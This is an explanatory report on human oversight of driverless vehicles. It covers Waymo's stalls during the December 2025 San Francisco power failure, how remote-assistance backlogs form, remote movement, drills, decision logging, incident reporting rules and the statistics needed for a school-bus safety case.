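A power failure stranded Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. It began with a substation fire and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Some of the cars stopped before junctions without power, and others stopped in the middle of them. They stayed still when they needed to move, which is the opposite of the Cruise car's error.

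Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. During one large outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. So many cars sent requests at the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

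San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the disruption and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. The figure of 1,500 may count some cars more than once, because Waymo had about 3,000 cars across six cities two months later. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

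Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It later announced several changes:

- The cars receive information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".
- A triage system ranks operational problems by urgency.
- Staff on the emergency hotline receive more training, after one response to the city took almost an hour.
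- Waymo revises its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had per car, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Without this information, outsiders cannot judge whether the changes would prevent another backlog.

Sending fewer requests is reasonable at a dark signal, because traffic law already requires drivers to treat it as a four-way stop. But police officers were directing traffic at some of the junctions that day, and a car following that rule could have driven against an officer's signal. The outage setting also must not make cars more likely to proceed without asking in other situations. For example, a car must still stop for a school bus with flashing lights when the power is out.

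### Working through a surge

A short calculation shows how quickly a backlog can form. If N cars send a request at once, A assistants are free and each answer takes s seconds, the time needed to clear the queue is

N × s / A

With 70 assistants each taking 30 seconds per request, the centre answers 140 requests a minute. Clearing 1,000 requests would take 1,000 × 30 / 70 = 429 seconds, or about seven minutes.

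The calculation assumes that all 70 assistants are free and qualified, that no car resolves its own question and that no new requests arrive. In February 2026, Waymo gave the figure of 70 for its worldwide operation, but it has not disclosed how many assistants were on duty during the outage. If half were busy with other cities, the queue would take 14 minutes. If each answer took 10 seconds, it would take less than two and a half minutes.

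New requests would have arrived in San Francisco, because a car that crossed one dark junction soon reached another. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a new request after driving for two minutes. At 140 answers a minute, each car receives an answer every 7.1 minutes on average. It drives for two minutes, then waits for about five, and repeats this until the power returns or the operator takes cars off the road.

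The usual ways of handling an unanswered request can make a surge worse. Under the school-bus requirement described earlier, an unanswered request goes to a second assistant after 30 seconds. If the same rule applied to dark signals, 930 of the 1,000 requests would enter the queue a second time. After three minutes, at least 580 cars would still be waiting, and each would trigger a call for field staff. During a surge, a request that has waited too long should move up the queue without creating a duplicate.

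The table compares three remedies for the original 1,000 requests:

| Remedy | Time to clear the queue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.1 minutes | |
| Twice as many assistants | 3.6 minutes | Staff with little to do on ordinary days |
| Answering the 100 most urgent requests first | 43 seconds for those 100; 7.1 minutes for the rest | A longer wait for other cars, and harm if the software misjudges urgency |
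| 80% fewer questions | 1.4 minutes | 800 decisions without a human check |

Relying on staffing alone would be expensive, since clearing the queue within a minute would take 500 assistants. Standby staff who need ten minutes to log in would be too late for a short surge, but they would help in an outage that lasts for hours.

Priority rules cost little and should be introduced first. Requests involving an injured person or a blocked emergency vehicle should go to the front of the queue, and calls from responders need their own staff. A request from a car waiting at a school bus can usually go near the back, because the car can wait there safely.

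The software must also account for where the cars are. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that some robotaxis blocked each other during the outage. If the third car in a line is blocking an ambulance, answering its request won't clear the way until the two cars ahead have moved.

Reducing the number of questions sent to a human saves the most time for the least money, but only where a clear rule can replace the human's answer. If the ADS made a dangerous mistake in one of every 400 decisions no longer sent to a human, the 800 such decisions would include two dangerous mistakes.

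An operator can also reduce the number of cars in service. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote assistants are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, adds staff or moves work to another centre. Having fewer cars in service is the best protection in a long outage if the operator acts early. For example, it could stop accepting trips once the average wait for a remote assistant passed one minute, while the cars could still reach places to park.

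### Moving a car as a last resort

Sometimes the ADS cannot move a car that has stopped in a dangerous place. Tesla's slow remote driving and Waymo's tool for prompting a car to creep forward are meant for these cases. The other five developers that answered Markey allow neither.

The table is based on an assumed total delay of 1.5 seconds, which covers the video, the person's reaction and the command, but not the time the car needs to accelerate or brake.

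| | Tesla | Waymo | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remote staff can do | Drive the car directly | Prompt it to move at fixed steering angles | Advise the ADS |
| Top speed | 10 mph | 2 mph | No remote driving |
| Distance covered before the car responds | 6.7 m | 1.3 m | |
| Time to move 20 m | About 4.5 s | About 22 s | Until the ADS can move or a crew arrives |

Tesla's approach is the most flexible. A remote operator could steer a car off a railway crossing or around debris without waiting for a crew. Tesla's software checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands.

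The main objection to remote driving is that the operator depends on delayed video and may not see someone close to the car. Ten miles an hour is also faster than the Cruise car was moving when it dragged the pedestrian. Tesla did not tell Markey whether the ADS still brakes for people while an operator is driving. Remote control of the steering and brakes also gives attackers a target, which Interiano cites as a reason Aurora decided to exclude it.

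Waymo's tool has a much narrower purpose, which is to move a stopped car onto the shoulder. At 2 mph, a mistake develops slowly and the car can stop within centimetres once it starts braking. But fixed steering angles limit its ability to avoid an obstacle, and the car may spend 20 seconds or more moving beside fast traffic. When Waymo replied to Markey, there was also no evidence from real emergencies.

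If nobody can move the car remotely, there is no risk of a remote driving mistake and attackers have no remote controls to take over. This works well when the ADS can still drive itself to safety or when the car has stopped in a quiet street. But if the car has stopped in a fast lane or on a railway crossing, a crew may arrive too late. Motional may send field staff to a car that its remote assistants cannot help, and its safety case would need to show how long they take to arrive.

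A slow, limited movement is easier to justify than full remote driving or no movement, provided the ADS continues to brake for people and obstacles. The developer should allow it only at listed types of location, such as fast roads and railway crossings. After a collision, nobody should use it until someone has confirmed that no one is under the car, because a car moving at even 2 mph can crush a person.

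### An exception drill

Koopman recommends that companies practise their crisis response regularly, since people easily abandon procedures under pressure. Drills should include contractors, because Cruise's remote assistants and at least one contractor at the scene apparently knew things that the company's managers learned only hours later.

The operator can run the drill twice a year and after any major change to staffing or the remote console. The cars and dummies stay on a closed track, while the remote assistants use their normal workstations. A separate group handles the real fleet. The assistants know the week of the drill but not its start time or content. Local police and firefighters take part, and an observer from outside the operating team records the times.

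The limits below are illustrative, and the operator would have to justify its own.

| Exercise | Pass criteria |
|---|---|
| The car hits a soft dummy, which ends up underneath it | The car stays still until a person at the scene confirms that the space is clear. An assistant reaches the right city's dispatchers within 60 seconds. The incident manager learns within 5 minutes that someone is under the car. |
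| An officer directs traffic at a dark junction, and a firefighter then asks for the car to move | The car follows the officer's signals. Staff answer the firefighter's call within 30 seconds, and the car clears the route within 2 minutes. |
| The tester cuts the link to one car waiting at a dummy school bus and to another that is moving | The waiting car stays where it is. The moving car stops outside the traffic lane. Neither uses an old answer when the link returns. |
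| The centre receives 1,000 simulated requests at once, including 20 urgent ones and 20 about buses with active signals | Assistants answer all the urgent requests within 60 seconds and give no wrong "pass" answer. The duty manager stops new trips within 5 minutes. Responders can still get through on the hotline. |
| The car stops on a dummy railway crossing and the ADS cannot plan a way off | Staff alert the railway's control centre within 60 seconds. If the company allows remote movement, the car leaves the crossing without touching a dummy pedestrian placed beside it. |

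The observer should also interrupt the drill and ask the incident manager what has happened so far. If the manager's account leaves out something a remote assistant has already seen, the operator has to fix the handover and repeat the exercise.

If the car moves with the dummy underneath it or passes the school bus, the operator should suspend driverless service until engineers have found the cause and the car has passed a repeat test. If staff are slow to answer the hotline, the operator may only need to add more staff, but it should run fewer cars until they are in place.

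## Monitoring the fleet and recording each human decision

An observer can time every step of a drill, but no observer is present in ordinary service, so the company has to reconstruct each of the remote assistant's decisions from its records. It therefore needs a complete record of every request, whether or not anything went wrong. Such a record of the January incident in Austin would settle questions that are still open, such as what the assistant saw.

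### A record of one decision

In this example, a robotaxi in Austin meets a school bus in the oncoming lane, and the assistant gives a wrong answer. All the values are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vehicle and versions | Car 0612; ADS 27.3.1; map 27.05; console 9.2; question text 14 |
| What the ADS perceived | 07:41:06.0: the car stops 18 m short of a stationary vehicle. Score for "school bus": 0.97. Score for "active signals": 0.31. A van partly hides the bus. |
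| Question | 07:41:08.0: "What are the signals on this bus doing?", with five permitted answers |
| Person | Assistant A-218 in Michigan; passed the Texas school-bus test on 11 January; fifth hour of the shift |
| What the person saw | 07:41:10.1: live video opens, 0.4 s old. 07:41:11.0: the 10-second replay starts, and the assistant watches the first 4 seconds. The stop arm appears in seconds 7 and 8. |
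| Answer | 07:41:16.3: "Pass: signals off" |
| What the ADS did with it | 07:41:16.5: the answer arrives. 07:41:16.9: the van moves, and the ADS detects the stop arm and rejects the answer. |
| Outcome | The car stays still. A child crosses at 07:41:24. The bus leaves at 07:41:52, and the car drives on three seconds later. |
| Later check | The bus's own camera shows active signals throughout. Wrong answer, not used. |

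The full record shows that the console accepted a "pass" before the replay had reached the stop arm. If the log held only the question and the answer, a reviewer might conclude that only the assistant was at fault, for being careless. Retraining the assistant would not fix the console for everyone else who uses it.

The scores matter as much as the final label because the 0.31 for active signals explains why the car requested help when it should have waited, and gives engineers a misreading to investigate. The later check also matters because a rejected answer may be right. Without the bus's camera, the company might have blamed the ADS for a false detection.

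Storing the video as the console displayed it is practical. Twenty seconds of video at 4 megabits a second takes up 10 megabytes, so 10,000 such requests a week would need about 100 gigabytes.

The company also needs an entry for every stopped school bus its cars meet, including those that produced no request.

### Making the times agree

The car and the remote centre each have a clock, and a small difference between them can reverse the recorded order of events. If the centre's clock were 0.8 seconds ahead, the centre would record the answer at 07:41:17.1, although the car had recorded rejecting it at 07:41:16.9. A reviewer might conclude that the car had reacted to some other message.

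Computers can measure the difference by exchanging a message. The car notes when it sends the message (t₁) and when the reply arrives (t₄). The centre notes when it receives the message (t₂) and when it replies (t₃). The centre's clock is then ahead of the car's by

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

If the car sends a message at 10.00 seconds and gets the reply at 10.31 by its own clock, and the centre receives the message at 10.95 and replies at 10.96 by its own clock, the difference between the clocks is (0.95 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.80 seconds.

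The formula assumes that messages take the same time in both directions. With Motional's figures of 300 milliseconds from the car and 80 milliseconds to it, the error would be 0.11 seconds. That is small enough to put most events at a school bus in order, but the one-second accuracy in the EU regulation is too coarse. The car should repeat the measurement regularly and store the result with each record.

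### Keeping records private and unaltered

A company has to keep records until the investigations that use them are over. A school district may report an illegal pass of a school bus weeks after it happens, and the NTSB inquiry in Austin could take more than a year. A company could keep video of routine requests for 90 days, records of school-bus decisions for three years, and anything linked to an incident until the last investigation closes. Version histories take up little space, so the company can keep them for the life of the vehicle.

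Keeping these records for a long time puts privacy at risk. The video may show children's faces, number plates and where a passenger lives. The records also show an employee's performance second by second. Routine reviewers can work with blurred faces and a code in place of the assistant's name. The company can encrypt the original and log everyone who opens it, with their reason. It should not blur the only copy, because an investigator may need to see which way a child was looking.

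A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it helps reveal later changes because almost any change to the file produces a different code. If each record contains the hash of the one before it, altering an old record breaks the chain from that point on. A company that controls the whole chain could still recalculate it, so it should send the latest hash to an outside assessor every day. Corrections then go into a new entry, leaving the original unchanged.

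A hash cannot show that an entry was true when the company wrote it, or that the company recorded every event. An assessor can check for gaps by comparing the cars' logs with the centre's, since both should contain the same requests.

### What each recorder leaves out

Three separate systems may hold evidence about the same few seconds. An event data recorder stores a car's movements around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the ADS did, such as when it was active and when it prompted a user to take over. A remote-session log is the company's record of its exchange with the assistant.

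| Recorder | What starts a recording | What it can show at the school bus | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | An airbag deployment or a sudden change of speed | Speed and braking just before a severe impact | Every illegal pass without a crash; the question and answer |
| DSSAD | Listed events, such as activation, a takeover request or an emergency manoeuvre | That the ADS was driving | What the assistant's screen displayed |
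| Remote-session log | A request, or an assistant opening a session | The video, question, answer and times | Encounters in which the car sent no request; the car's full sensor data |

An event data recorder can miss a serious collision with a pedestrian. Under UN Regulation 160, which covers these recorders in cars, one trigger is a speed change of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If a 2,200 kg car hits a 30 kg child at 27 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 0.4 km/h. Unless an airbag or a pedestrian-protection device deploys, the recorder may save no data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN negotiators will consider trigger sensitivity and the survival of data after a crash in their next round of work on these recorders, with a proposal planned for April 2027.

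The DSSAD has its own rules, in UN Regulations 157 and 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April proposal to require Regulation 185's recorder to store images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. That window would miss part of the exchange in the example. Images triggered by the request would end at 07:41:15.0, before the assistant answered, and images triggered by the rejection of the answer would begin at 07:41:09.9, after the car had sent the question. The UN forum's June vote also amended the data recording specifications, so a manufacturer should take the recording window from the adopted text.

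Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, describes requirements to protect the vehicle's recorder from unauthorised access and manipulation, and to make its data retrievable through an electronic interface. These safeguards don't cover the remote centre's log, which sits on a company server and which the company has to protect separately. If both records include the same request number, an investigator can match them.

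### Which failures an authority hears about

The European Commission's 2022 regulation separates in-service monitoring from in-service reporting, so a company may record a wrong answer accurately and never have to report it. Monitoring covers data that the manufacturer collects and data from other sources, which could include a school bus's camera. Reporting covers only what the manufacturer then passes on.

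| Rule | What the company must report | Would a wrong answer without a crash count? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Safety-relevant occurrences after deployment | Possibly, if the illegal pass meets the definition of a reportable occurrence |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, original text | Critical occurrences without delay; others within a month or in a yearly report | Probably, because non-critical occurrences can include interaction with a remote operator |
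| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Serious ADS crashes within five days; minor ones above a damage threshold monthly | No |
| California | Collisions; police notices of noncompliance | Only if an officer issues a notice |

UN News (2026) reports that the new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously after deployment. The draft required them to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A crash with injuries clearly qualifies, but two companies could classify an illegal pass with no child nearby differently.

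Guidance may narrow that difference. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a draft guidance document with reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. The document is meant to explain the regulation without adding obligations, and negotiators were aiming for adoption in March 2027. They have also listed remote assistance and in-service reporting for the next phase of work. That phase would be a good time to state that a wrong human answer that changes what a vehicle does is reportable by itself.

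The EU regulation offers the best chance of a report today, but an illegal pass might appear only in a yearly summary, too late to protect the next child. A manufacturer also has to check the current consolidated version, dated March 2026.

In the United States, a crash triggers reporting under NHTSA's order. The June 2025 amendment replaced the one-day deadline that applied to Cruise with five days. The five-day deadline covers serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is struck while walking or cycling. In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate the data collection for three years in a modified form. The agency said the changes reduced the burden on companies and "sharpened the focus on safety critical information". Fewer reports about minor crashes may well help its analysts, but the order still doesn't routinely give them information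 about failed oversight. One planned chapter of NHTSA's voluntary guidance would cover data monitoring and reporting.

California's testing permits have long required a report within ten days of any collision that causes injury or damage. The current permit rules may require other reports. The state depends on the new police notices to learn of an illegal pass, but an officer on the street cannot tell whether a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

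Crash reports are a slow source of evidence about oversight. The hypothetical fleet described earlier takes five wrong actions a week. If one in 1,000 of these leads to a crash, the authority would receive its first report after about 200 weeks on average, or nearly four years. A permit or contract could shorten this delay by requiring a report within five days whenever a car acts on a wrong answer about a high-risk action.

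### Indicators and how they mislead

Companies need indicators that move before anyone is hurt. These six cover both remote assistants and fallback users.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per mile | Requests, divided by miles driven by the ADS | It falls when cars drive more on motorways, or when overconfident software stops asking |
| Share answered late | Requests that passed the time limit unanswered, divided by all requests that needed an answer | It falls if the centre extends the limit or assistants rush |
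| Wrong-answer rate | Wrong answers, divided by answers that reviewers have checked | It mixes needless waits with dangerous passes, and reviewers may check mostly easy cases |
| Share of wrong answers used | Wrong answers the car acted on, divided by all wrong answers | It falls if assistants make more harmless errors that the ADS rejects easily |
| Missed requests | Encounters that needed a request but produced none, divided by all that needed one | A bus that the ADS never recognised may be missing from both numbers |
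| Takeover failures | Takeover requests after which the user lacked stable control in time, divided by all takeover requests | A hand on the wheel may count as success |

Two of these measures can move in opposite directions while safety improves. Suppose a centre gives 20,000 answers in March, 20 of them wrong, and the cars act on 10 of the wrong ones. In April, better software settles the easy questions without asking the centre, which now gives only 10,000 answers. Again 20 are wrong, but the cars act on five of them. The wrong-answer rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, yet the number of wrong actions has halved, provided the software made no new errors in the questions it settled.

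Because of that proviso, the number of missed requests has to appear with the other figures. The company should also report separate rates for illegal school bus passes that followed a wrong answer and those that occurred without a request. The school district's cameras can provide a count of illegal passes that does not depend on the cars' detections.

The European Commission has proposed safety performance indicators for the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as injuries, while leading indicators count precursors such as near misses. Researchers tested some leading indicators on a large American collection of recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time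 to collision scored 0.832.

Both measures are useful for general driving, but they would probably miss an illegal pass. A car that drives past a stop arm at 15 mph may have an empty lane ahead, with plenty of distance and no likely collision. An indicator for human oversight therefore has to count traffic violations as well as near misses.

### How companies review sessions

Aurora describes its reviews in some detail. According to Interiano, recording begins when a specialist opens the remote-assistance tool, and Aurora links each session to that specialist's user ID. It reviews the recordings to improve its product and internal policies. When a specialist makes an error, Aurora applies methods for investigating human error and may change the tool as well as the procedure. If a crash or other safety event happens during an active session, Aurora's safety organisation must analyse it.

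Because the recording starts at that point, the truck's own log has to cover requests that nobody opens and the time a truck spends waiting. Analysis is mandatory only after a safety event, so an incorrect suggestion that caused no trouble might get only the ordinary product review, although it could be the best warning of the next crash. Aurora did not tell Markey what share of sessions it reviews.

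Tesla's remote sessions need a fuller record because its operators may steer a slow-moving car themselves. A reviewer needs to see each steering, speed and braking command beside the delayed video the operator was watching when they gave it. The log should also show exactly when control passed from the ADS to the operator and back. Otherwise, the company could attribute a collision to whichever had just given up control.

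Random checks alone are a poor way to find rare mistakes. If 10 of 10,000 answers are wrong and reviewers check a random 200, they have about an 82% chance of missing all 10. The company should review every "pass" answer given at a school bus, every answer that the ADS rejected and every case in which two assistants disagreed. Reviewers who have not seen the original answers can then check a sample of the rest.

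### Should request rates be public?

Some of the companies' reasons for withholding their request rates from Markey are stronger than others. Besides the lack of a standard measure, May Mobility argued that its rate keeps changing as its technology improves and that past results do not predict future ones. Aurora said only that the frequency varies and that it has the procedures to support its trucks. It treats operational details as commercially sensitive and offered Markey a briefing that would protect them.

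The rate is commercially sensitive because a rival could use it to estimate how mature the software is and how much the remote centre costs to run. But changes in the rate are a reason to publish it as a dated series, and the lack of a standard is a reason to write one. Even without a standard, a company's figures would show how its dependence on people changed, as long as it kept the same definition.

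Publishing the rate could also do harm, although the companies did not stress this. If investors and journalists treat a low rate as a sign of good software, a company has a reason to raise the threshold at which its cars ask a human for help. The rate would then fall because the cars were making more doubtful decisions alone.

The case for disclosure is even stronger where the public bears the risk, as it did in San Francisco during the power failure. Companies could give the authority that issues their permits the full set of indicators under common definitions, sharing the commercially sensitive parts in confidence. They can hardly call offences committed on public streets trade secrets, so the public should get the outcomes, including illegal passes per 1,000 bus encounters and the number of wrong answers that cars acted on.

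### From an alert to a suspension

An indicator improves safety only if someone is required to act on it. In the school-bus example, the alert should go out at 07:41:16.9, when the ADS rejected the "pass". The car was safe, but the same wrong answer might have let another car with a worse view proceed. The limits below are illustrative.

| Stage | What starts it | What happens | Who can order it |
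|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | One wrong or rejected "pass" | The system locks the records and notifies an analyst within 10 minutes | Automatic |
| Investigation | Reviewers confirm that the answer was wrong | Staff search for similar cases in every city and test the console | The safety manager |
| Restriction | A car passes active signals, or three confirmed wrong answers share a cause | Cars avoid streets near school stops at pick-up and drop-off, or carry a safety driver | The duty manager or the permit authority |
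| Suspension | Another illegal pass despite the restriction, or missing records | Driverless service stops in the affected area | The company's safety board or the permit authority |

The duty manager can act within minutes, so the company should not wait for an authority to act. But it loses revenue when it restricts service, and Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop during school hours. Someone outside the company therefore also has to have the power to restrict a fleet.

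In the United States that power lies mainly with the states. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 and later barred Waymo from freeways but not from other streets. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, Texas now requires commercial driverless services to have state authorisation, which its Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or withdraw if a service endangers the public. A school district can give the department evidence but cannot order a service to stop. A national recall through NHTSA usually takes longer than a local restriction.

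Type approval splits the power differently. Switzerland asked whether certain powers of approval authorities in the draft of Regulation 185 would also belong to countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The United Kingdom's delegate replied that only the authority that granted the approval would have them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A country where these vehicles make illegal passes may then have to persuade a foreign authority to act, or use its own traffic and operating laws. A fleet operator should list the approving authority, the local authority and their emergency contacts before it starts service.

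A suspension must also take effect safely. If the operator disables the ADS in every car at once, hundreds may stop in traffic, as they did in the San Francisco power failure. The order should normally stop new trips first and send the cars to depots or parking places. It should halt them immediately only if driving there would be more dangerous than stopping.

Closing an investigation takes as much care as opening one. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance under which manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but could close a case without having carried out every corrective action they identified. That is sensible when a fix would create a greater hazard elsewhere. The closing entry should then give the reason, name the person who accepted the remaining risk and list the events that would reopen the case. For the wrong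 answer in the example, one such event would be another "pass" from an assistant who had not finished the replay.

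## Judging whether the evidence shows that oversight works

An investigation explains one wrong answer, but a company also has to show that its oversight will work at the thousands of other school buses its cars will encounter. It makes that argument in the safety case, which an assessor from an authority, a customer or an independent firm then checks for weak points.

### The argument for the school-bus requirement

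Tests cannot prove that a company's cars never pass a school bus with active signals, so the company has to claim a rate it is prepared to defend, such as fewer than one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters with such buses. Five smaller claims support this one, and the company should write down in advance what would defeat each of them.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car asks when it should | A check of all recorded bus encounters, including those found only by the school district's cameras | A car passes a possible school bus without an approval |
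| A person can answer | Waiting times at the busiest hour; the age and completeness of the picture; drill results | The picture leaves out the stop arm, or assistants meet the time limit by skipping the replay |
| The answer is right | Hidden test questions with known answers | Assistants can recognise the test questions, or several wrong "pass" answers share a cause |
| The car acts on the answer properly | Track tests with wrong, late and missing answers | The car uses an expired "pass", or moves while its own sensors detect a signal |
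| All this still holds after changes | Replay and repeated tests for each new version of the software, console, wording or staffing plan | Somebody made a change that nobody reviewed |

Companies sometimes calculate a low overall failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose assistants report 1 in 100 active signals as off, and the ADS fails to detect 1 in 10. Multiplying gives 1 in 1,000. But under the school-bus requirement, the car sends a request only when the ADS has not detected an active signal, so the ADS has already missed the signal in every request about an active one. Unless the view improves while the car waits, the failure rate for those requests is close to 1 in 100.

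The argument also has to cover more than the car. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium that publishes guidelines for vehicle software, sets out claim structures for two contexts. One covers everything that contributes to the overall service, which for a robotaxi should include the remote centre. The other covers the vehicle's life from development to decommissioning, which should include software updates.

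### What UL 4600 and UN Regulation 185 require

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and lists many topics it must address, including interaction with people, data links, maintenance and changes over the product's life. The company must also tie safety indicators to its claims and have an independent assessor check the case. UL 4600 does not set an acceptable crash rate or a minimum number of tests. An assessor can therefore find a safety case complete and well supported but still disagree with the level of risk the company chose.

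UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, would require a safety case for approval. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer has to show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while a designated assessor may review it under the parallel Global Technical Regulation. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that no single validation method is enough, so manufacturers have to combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data.

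The tests also have to cover the situations the vehicle could reasonably meet. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs that require the manufacturer to explain how it selected its scenarios and which metrics and targets it used to judge "reasonable ODD coverage" (coverage of the operational design domain). Assessors then check whether the tests are suitable in "coverage, consistency, and relevance". Mileage alone would not be enough, but the same paragraphs count real-world testing as one of three pillars. Foretellix, which sells software for this kind of testing, therefore goes too far when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence.

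Coverage and sample size are separate problems. Four kinds of light, three bus positions, four obstructions, three road layouts and three signal states make 432 combinations. Testing each one once gives good coverage but almost no information about how often the oversight fails. Testing one combination 30,000 times gives a good estimate of the failure rate for that combination but leaves the other 431 untested.

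An assessor can't treat the regulation's assessment section as a complete list of checks. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper from September 2026 that found requirements with no matching assessment provision and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

Guidance will help only partly. A version submitted to UNECE's vehicle forum in November 2026 covers the structure of the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes an earlier proposal for the introduction, which states that the guidance's examples are not compulsory and that authorities should assess each case on its own merits. This flexibility suits a technology with many designs, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same remote centre.

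### How many correct answers are enough

Suppose the company claims that its assistants wrongly answer "pass" to fewer than 1 in 10,000 hazardous questions, meaning questions about a bus with active signals. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. A test with no errors therefore needs about 30,000 answers to support the claim. Each error raises the number:

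| Errors found | Answers needed if reviewers find every error | Answers needed if reviewers find 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37,500 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 59,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 79,000 |

The last column matters for answers given in ordinary service, where a reviewer has to determine afterwards whether each answer was right. The company can measure what share of wrong answers its reviewers catch by mixing known wrong answers into their work. If they catch 40 out of 50, the best estimate is 80%, but with 95% confidence the true share could be as low as about 68%. At 68%, an error-free record would need about 44,000 answers.

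Hazardous questions may also be rare. If they make up 1% of all questions, the company needs 3 million questions to collect 30,000 hazardous ones. At 10,000 questions a week, that takes nearly six years. Planting recorded scenes among the real questions is much quicker. At 15 seconds each, including the 10-second replay, 30,000 planted questions take 125 hours of staff time.

A company can make the test look far easier by stating the error rate as a share of all "pass" answers. If 1% of questions are hazardous and assistants get 1% of those wrong, only about 1 in 10,000 of their "pass" answers is wrong. Testing 300 hazardous scenes without an error, a hundredth of the earlier number, would support that claim. But the claim holds only while hazardous questions stay rare. If new software settles most of the easy cases and the hazardous share rises to 10%, the same assistants will be wrong in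 about 1 in 900 "pass" answers, although their skill has not changed.

The assessor should agree the size of the test and the permitted number of errors before the test starts. A remote centre with a true error rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the claimed 1 in 10,000, would still make at least one error in 63% of tests with 30,000 questions. Its managers would be tempted to explain the error away and start again. Repeating the test also makes it easier for a bad centre to pass. A centre with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of making no errors in a single test, but a 40% chance of at least one error-free result in ten tests. The assessor therefore needs the results of every attempt, including those the company abandoned.

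### Errors that share a cause

The 3/n rule assumes that answers are independent, but errors in a remote centre tend to come in groups. A tired night shift may make several in an hour. Strong video compression on a console may hide the flashing lights from everyone who uses it. Low sun on one street may mislead every assistant who sees that bus stop at the same time of day. Software errors also come in groups, as Waymo found when it linked 12 citations to a single defect.

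Suppose a company tests 300 different scenes and shows each one to 100 assistants. It has 30,000 answers, but far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. A standard rough correction divides the number of answers by

1 + (k − 1) × r

where k is the number of answers in each group and r measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different scenes) to 1 (identical). With k = 100 and r = 0.05, the divisor is 5.95. The 30,000 answers are then worth about 5,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700. If every assistant always answered a given scene in the same way, the test would be worth only 300 trials.

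The company can't estimate r from a test without errors, because there are no errors to compare. It has to use harder tests in which assistants made mistakes, or assume a cautious value. Adding more scenes usually helps more than collecting more answers to the same scenes. The company should also report results separately for each shift, console version and type of scene.

Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier tests because those tests were of a different system. Koopman argues that if Waymo's failures at school buses were new in autumn 2025, miles driven safely on earlier software did not predict how the new software would behave around school buses.

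Old results don't always become worthless. Suppose assistants answered 30,000 hazardous questions without an error, and a new console then changes the picture in 5% of scenes. The 28,500 answers about unchanged scenes still count if engineers can show that those pictures really are identical. The company then tests 1,500 changed scenes, again without an error. The bound for the unchanged scenes is 3/28,500 and the bound for the changed ones is 3/1,500, so the combined bound is

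0.95 × 3/28,500 + 0.05 × 3/1,500 = 0.0002

The combined bound is 1 in 5,000, twice the original. Because it combines two separate 95% bounds, its guaranteed confidence is only 90%. If the company can't show which scenes changed, it can use only the 1,500 new answers, which support a bound no lower than 1 in 500.

Frequent releases can make this problem permanent. At 1,000 planted questions a week, a full test takes 30 weeks. If the console or the question wording changes every six weeks, no version will be in use long enough to be fully tested, and the safety case will depend on the company's analysis of what each change affected.

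### What each kind of test can prove

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Field data | What cars and assistants did on real streets, including situations nobody had thought of | How often rare failures occur, unless exposure is very large; failures that no camera or witness recorded |
| Replay of recorded encounters | Whether a new version would have sent the same requests | How events would have unfolded if the car had behaved differently |
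| Simulation | The effect of changing one thing at a time, such as sun angle or the moment a child steps out | Anything the simulator models badly; how a real assistant would answer |
| Planted test questions | How often assistants answer correctly when the truth is known | Whether the car would have asked, or what it would have done with the answer |

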